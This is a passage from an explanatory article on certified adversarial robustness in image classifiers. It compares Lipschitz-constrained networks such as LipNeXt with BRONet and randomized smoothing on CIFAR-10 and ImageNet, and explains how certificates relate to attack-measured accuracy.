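With a Lipschitz constant L of 1, the safe ℓ2 radius g/(√2·L) from the first section is the gap between the top two scores divided by √2. A gap of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.14, or 36/255, the most common radius in this work. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of these networks, that the certificate needs only one pass through the network. It also has no chance of being wrong, unlike a certificate from random samples.

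This certificate is in the ℓ2 norm, so converting it to ℓ∞ shrinks the certified radius by the same factor of √d. Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant directly in the ℓ∞ norm avoids the conversion. For example, a classifier that reads a single coordinate has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in both norms.

Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to require so much computation that most of these networks stayed small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update the matrices by small rotations, which they can approximate with little computation, and correct the accumulated errors once per pass through the data. They also replace convolutions within each channel with shifts of the image by one position. They prove that, if the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution within one channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

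### How much can researchers certify?

The table gives the best results that Hu and colleagues report for 1-Lipschitz networks on each dataset, next to those of BRONet, a network from 2025. All radii are in the ℓ2 norm.

| Dataset | Radius | LipNeXt, unaltered images | LipNeXt, certified | BRONet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% | 67.4% |
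| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% | 54.5% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | not reported |

The CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt has 512 million parameters, and the ImageNet versions have two billion. Both CIFAR-10 networks were trained on additional artificial images, as was BRONet on ImageNet. Without such images, LipNeXt's best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 was 73.2%, which fits Prach and Lampert's finding that these networks need a lot of data. Making the layers four times as wide also raised certified accuracy at radius 1 on 400 ImageNet classes, from 22.9% to 30.0%.

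Smoothing has certified higher accuracies than these. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. A certificate at 0.5 also covers the smaller radius of 36/255, so smoothing certifies at least 49% there, compared with LipNeXt's 41.2%. But Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 pictures, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues consider even that chance too high for security-critical uses. They also object to the thousands of passes through the network that smoothing requires for each picture.

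All of these guarantees are small when converted to the ℓ∞ norm. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 covers a change of up to 0.65 brightness steps in every value. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the same radius covers up to 0.09 steps.

### Comparing certificates with attacks

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, if both use the same norm and radius. The 81.7% that Hu and colleagues certified is not comparable with the 74% in attack tests on CIFAR-10 because the two figures use different norms. An ℓ∞ attack of eight brightness steps can have an ℓ2 length 12 times the certified radius.

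Even for a single network, the two figures may differ because the attack missed errors or because the certificate understates the safe radius, and the gap between them does not show which figure is closer to the truth. For example, a 1-Lipschitz network's certificate is calculated as if an attacker could make the scores converge as fast as the constant allows. If the scores change only a tenth as fast around a picture, the true safe radius is about ten times the certified one.

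An exact method can either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. But computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units.

A certificate can prove that a robust classifier exists, at least for a given test set. LipNeXt is certified to classify 81.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under every ℓ2 change up to 0.14. It gets 7.3% of the images wrong without any attack. The remaining 11% are classified correctly but not certified. They may be vulnerable, or the certificate may be too weak to cover them, so a low certified accuracy is not evidence that robust classification is impossible.

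Brau and colleagues write that the gap between certified and attack-measured robustness has narrowed over the past decade. If the gap closed completely for one network, we would know exactly how robust that network is, but another network could still be more robust.
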